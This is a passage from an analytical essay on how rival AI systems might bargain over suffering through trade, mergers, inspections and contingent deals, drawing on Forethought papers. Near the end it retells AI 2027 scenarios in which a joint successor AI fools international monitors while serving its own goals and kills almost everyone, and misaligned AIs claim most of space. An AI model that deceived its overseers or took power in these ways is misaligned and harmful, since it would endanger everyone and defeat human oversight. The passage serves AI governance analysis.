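C could instead give B resources in exchange for keeping its factories painful. C would cede up to about 4.5% of all resources, which is most of what it owns, and B would then make about 0.895 paperclips. To beat this offer, A would have to cede about 6.3% instead of 1.7%. A has enough to do that, but it would no longer have enough left to buy out C completely.

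Rivals can also agree on a deal about suffering when their estimates of their own strength differ too much for them to agree on a division. Suppose only A and B are competing, and A thinks it has a 20% chance of winning while B thinks its own chance is 95%. They cannot agree to divide territory, because A wants B to have no more than 80% and B wants at least 95%. But they would both accept painless production, which gives B 0.98 paperclips instead of the 0.95 it expects from fighting and gives A no suffering instead of the 0.8 units it expects. They can make this deal even though at least one of them is wrong about its strength.

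### Monitoring and reach

Division with trade and a merger of A and B both bring suffering down to 1.0, but they could fail in different ways.

If A and B divide the territory, A has to keep checking B's factories. Suppose A can inspect only 80% of B's territory and B goes back to the painful process in the rest. This adds about 0.17 units of suffering. A merged successor doesn't need inspections, but A and B might build it wrongly. If its goal lacked a term for suffering, it would run painful factories on the 95% of resources that A and B had pooled, adding 0.95 units. On these numbers, A should prefer the merger only if it thinks the chance of this mistake is below about 18%.

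If the AIs divide territory, cheating is easier to correct than a mistake in a merged successor's goal, because A could hand over its 1.7% in instalments and stop if it found a factory that caused pain.

But B might attack A after the division and take back what it had conceded. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses how the United States and China could prevent a similar breach if they agreed to share future resources. They could grow at the same pace, retaliate against small violations, and monitor each other, as the nuclear powers did with satellites and inspections under arms control treaties. This would work only if each side could see what the other was building, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation. According to the paper, one side might be able to build the key technologies in secret.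 A is also much weaker than B, so its retaliation might not do much damage.

Inspections would be even harder across galaxies. Tomasik asks what would stop whoever controls a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent there. He thinks it might work better to settle members of every faction in each galaxy, so that they could keep one another in check. But one faction might wipe out the others in some galaxy, and nobody elsewhere might be able to confirm it or intervene.

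A merged successor could spread the same goal everywhere, which would also stop any party from cheating by colonising more than its share. The suffering term would then apply in every region the successor reached, and to any process that met the term's definition of suffering. A's contract with B would cover only what they had thought to include. If it covered only factories and B later began simulating the evolution of animals, A would have to bargain again and probably make another concession. The contract would not apply to C's territory.

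The Forethought paper suggests that society could restrict how people use the resources they gain from early deals, for example to prevent what others regard as major harms. But it also suggests limiting such deals to ownership, with no plans for how to use the resources. Limiting deals to ownership would be a sensible precaution against hasty commitments, but on its own it would leave B free to run every factory in a way that causes pain.

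### Who the single winner would be

If A were certain to win, it would have no reason to compromise, because a sole successor built by A would cause no suffering in this example, while any compromise might leave some. If B or C were going to win, even a modest compromise could be an improvement. But the parties have to choose before they know the winner.

Someone who wanted to reduce suffering could try to help A win. Moving one percentage point of the chance of victory from B to A reduces expected suffering by 0.01 units. Moving it from C reduces expected suffering by 0.20 units if it goes to A and 0.19 if it goes to B. Each point taken from a cruel system therefore reduces suffering far more than a point moved from an indifferent system to a compassionate one. A deal between A and B for painless production reduces expected suffering by 0.85 units, as much as giving A all of B's chances.

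Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that humans who keep control of a winning AI could be making a serious mistake if they assume they are in A's position. They distinguish suffering caused by people misusing AI, by uncontrolled AI with unintended goals, and by uncontrolled AI that has faithfully adopted flawed human values. They think AI safety discussions have overlooked the third kind. An AI could match the values of the society that built it and still give little priority to preventing suffering.

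Such an AI might expand factory farming or spread wild animals to new places. It might create many more human lives that contain severe, chronic suffering, or pursue some measure of success that leaves suffering out. It might also prevent later moral progress by locking in current practices. Leighton and Veldran list these as possibilities without saying how likely they are, but several would only require present practices to continue on a larger scale.

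Animals already get little attention in work on governing AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a review of governance frameworks, which found that they systematically excluded animals' interests. The rare mentions of animals usually treated them as resources for people or as parts of an ecosystem.

If two human-aligned systems shared these attitudes, merging them would not help, because neither would bring a strong concern for suffering to the compromise. Such a merger could even be worse for animals than a victory for B, which has no interest in meat or wilderness. However, people who care a little about animals may come to care more. An aligned system that stayed open to correction could adopt their new values, while B would have no reason to change.

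Forethought's paper gives another reason to worry about a single winner. A lone autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone, and nobody could leave. With even two separate systems, people could compare them and the systems could trade. A would welcome trading partners, but adding parties raises the chance that at least one is cruel. If each of ten parties independently had a 5% chance of being like C, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was. The expected share of resources controlled by cruel parties would still be 5%, the same as with a single winner drawn from the same group, but a future devoted entirely to cruelty would be much less likely.

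### What a war would destroy

*The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* lists more intense conflict and concentrated power among the ways AI could increase suffering. A war between rival AI systems could bring both, since it would harm people directly and might leave one system in charge of everything.

But war also destroys resources, some of which would have been used to run painful processes. If a war destroyed a tenth of all resources, expected suffering afterwards would fall from 1.85 to 1.665 units, a reduction of 0.185. If the war itself caused less suffering than that, total suffering would be lower than under a peaceful division without trade.

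This comparison leaves out division with trade, the better alternative, which reduces suffering to 1.0 without a war. A war would have to destroy about 46% of all resources to match that, even if nobody suffered in the fighting.

A war on Earth would also probably destroy a much smaller share of what matters over the long term. It might wreck most existing factories and data centres, but nearly all the resources in space would remain, and the winner could rebuild and use them. The war would delay painful processes but prevent few of them, and its victims would suffer in the meantime.

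War is also when parties are most likely to carry out their threats. A 2% chance that someone carries out a threat to cause 20 units of suffering adds 0.4 expected units, more than twice the suffering that the destruction prevented. Fighting might rush the survivors into building systems with fewer safeguards.

In this example, A's only goal is to prevent suffering, so it would be just as satisfied with an empty universe as with a painless one and has no objection to destruction that causes no suffering. Most people who want to prevent suffering also value human and animal lives, and would regard such destruction as a catastrophe. A party that really had A's values would be hard to trust. B might attack first, fearing that A would rather destroy everything than keep a bargain.

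If war is wasteful, rational parties should usually be able to avoid it. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects their chances of winning. Two evenly matched bull seals competing for 100 females could take 50 each and avoid injury. Seals fight anyway, perhaps because fighting is an easier way to find out who would win than estimating, or because each side gains by appearing stronger than it is. AI systems might make better estimates, but they would have the same reason to exaggerate their strength.

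### Fixing the terms too early or too late

A merger may have to last as long as the successor does. If A and B merge early, they settle on a definition of suffering and a weight for it before anyone knows which systems can suffer or how common suffering will be.

Suppose A and B divide their resources, A trades some of its share for painless production, and they later discover that B's computers cause 2 units of suffering. B could prevent this by giving up a further 5% of its maximum output. A still has 8.3% of all resources and could compensate B with about 4.7%. If they had merged under a goal that counted only suffering in factories, A would have had nothing left to offer, and the successor would have had no reason to change its computers. A broader definition of suffering might have avoided this, but B might not have agreed to it.

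Waiting also has risks, because A may lose its bargaining power. Suppose A has a 2% chance of beating B, which is just enough to persuade B to make all its production painless. If they wait, new information is equally likely to change A's chance to 0% or 4%. At 4%, A still gets entirely painless production, the same deal it could have had before. At 0%, it gets no concession. Waiting therefore raises expected suffering from 0 to 0.5 units, even though A's average chance of winning stays at 2%.

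Forethought's paper on post-AGI agreements makes a similar argument about great powers. In its example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost all future resources. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, far less than the 5,000 it would get from an even split.

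Together, the two countries need only 200 units to match what they expect from competing, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to share. The surplus shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. It is about 60% of the total when the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning, and about 9% when that chance is 99%. An even split is acceptable to both as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

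News could also make the odds more even, but the average surplus still falls with time, because a shift towards even odds adds less to it than an equal shift away removes. Even the country that is ahead should be willing to settle early, because the weaker one can offer it enough of the surplus to make waiting unattractive. The argument assumes that both sides agree on the odds and that an early deal would hold. It also measures resources rather than suffering, so a very good deal by this standard could still leave painful processes running in both territories.

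Bargaining early could also help because, as Forethought's earlier essay notes, parties become harder to satisfy once they are extremely rich.

The main risk of early deals, according to the paper, is that people will make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A party that cares about suffering could make a similar mistake if it traded most of its influence for painless factories and later learned that most suffering occurred elsewhere.

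### Terms that depend on what people learn

The parties could make some terms depend on future discoveries. In one of the paper's examples, Clara cares more than David about owning resources if they could relieve a lot of wild-animal suffering. They agree that David will pay Clara if the resources turn out to have that use, and that she will pay him if they don't. Unlike the earlier bets that shifted the parties' weights, this deal can benefit both even if they agree about the probabilities.

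In another example, Ava and Ben each expect to own 50 units of resources. A particular moral theory has a 10% chance of turning out to be correct, and Ava thinks each unit can do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben doesn't care either way. They agree that Ava will get all of Ben's units if the theory is correct, and Ben will get 6 of Ava's if it is not. The trade raises Ben's expected holdings from 50 to 50.4 units and Ava's expected impact from 545 to about 1,040.

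A could make a similar deal about whether simple programs can suffer. If they can, A gets more resources to protect them, and if they can't, B gets more paperclips. With one equally rich partner, A could at most about double its resources in the case it cares about. In a large market, A could increase its expected impact up to tenfold if that case has a 10% chance, however much good each unit of resources would do.

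These deals have to be made before anyone knows the answer. Someone must also decide what the answer is, and there is no accepted test for suffering in programs. Forethought suggests that the parties could agree in advance to put a precisely worded question to a future AI that both trusted, and cancel the deal if it reached no conclusion. They would still have to agree on the AI and the wording, and B would have a reason to prefer wording under which most programs would not count as suffering.

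The paper also discusses ways to limit the damage from a bad early deal. Society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps at 10%, or require a clause that cancels the deal if a later AI judges that it was badly conceived when the parties made it. A first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

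*How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends that major new institutions for governing superintelligence expire unless their members renew them. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led international project that began under interim agreements and built the first global communications satellite network.

Temporary agreements protect A from being stuck with a bad definition, but if A has become weaker by the time the agreement expires, B can demand better terms. As the date approaches, both may race to improve their positions, and the original agreement might collapse. After a complete merger, the original parties no longer exist as separate powers, so an expiry date has little effect unless someone independent of the successor can enforce it. A could keep a small reserve outside the merger for this purpose, but B would want one too, and the two reserves might eventually become rivals.

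### Proposals for a shared successor

Forethought's paper considers several ways to enforce a deal between the United States and China, some of which come close to a merger. The two countries could jointly build an impartial military run by AI systems bound to uphold the agreement. They could also gradually combine functions that both perform, as European Union members did with trade policy and competition rules, until they depended too much on each other to fight. The paper cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI together. On balance, the paper is optimistic that some mix of these methods would work, but it notes that leaders might find them too strange or untested.

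A jointly built military would enforce whatever the two countries had agreed on. If they had agreed only on borders, it would protect both countries' factories, even those that cause suffering.

A bolder proposal, made in response to the paper, is for the United States and China to build one "consensus" superintelligence to pursue what is good instead of enforcing a division. With only one system, enforcement would largely cease to be a problem. This might also avoid fixing the weight of suffering too early, because the system could keep investigating what is good. If it concluded that preventing suffering was very important, it might act much more like A than a system bound by any bargain between the two governments would.

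But the governments would have to decide what counts as a good investigation, and Forethought doubts that long reflection will lead people with different starting points to the same moral views. If "good" meant only what both governments already accepted, the system could have the flawed values that concern Leighton and Veldran. The proposal is also far from current politics. Some would prefer the two countries to agree not to build a superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make one safe, and to discuss its goals later.

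*AI 2027* shows how a joint successor could go wrong even if both governments wanted it. In the story, the American and Chinese AIs present their joint successor, Consensus-1, as a system that wants both countries and everyone else to flourish. America ceremonially replaces its old chips under international monitoring. The monitors can confirm that the old system is gone, but they can't tell that the new one serves only the AIs' own goals.

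After Consensus-1 kills almost everyone, its robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for future study or revival. It also keeps genomes and some brain scans of animals. The story doesn't cover what happens to these records, but a system with no concern for suffering would have no reason to avoid painful simulations if they were useful to it.

In AI Futures Project's later scenario, the three AIs divide space instead of merging their goals. Two of them, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have goals that conflict with human interests. They estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, but together they get 75% of space. The third, Elara-3, represents the United States and its allies and would probably win a war. It accepts the remaining 25% because it wants to avoid the death and destruction of war and, like the humans it represents, would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything.

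A party that hated suffering might give away territory for the same reason. In the story, the agreement divides space, and the other two AIs are then free to use their shares for "their own alien pursuits". Elara-3 could have asked for conditions on those pursuits. If painless methods reduced the other AIs' output by 2%, as in the paperclip example, Elara-3 could have fully compensated them with about 1.5% of space.
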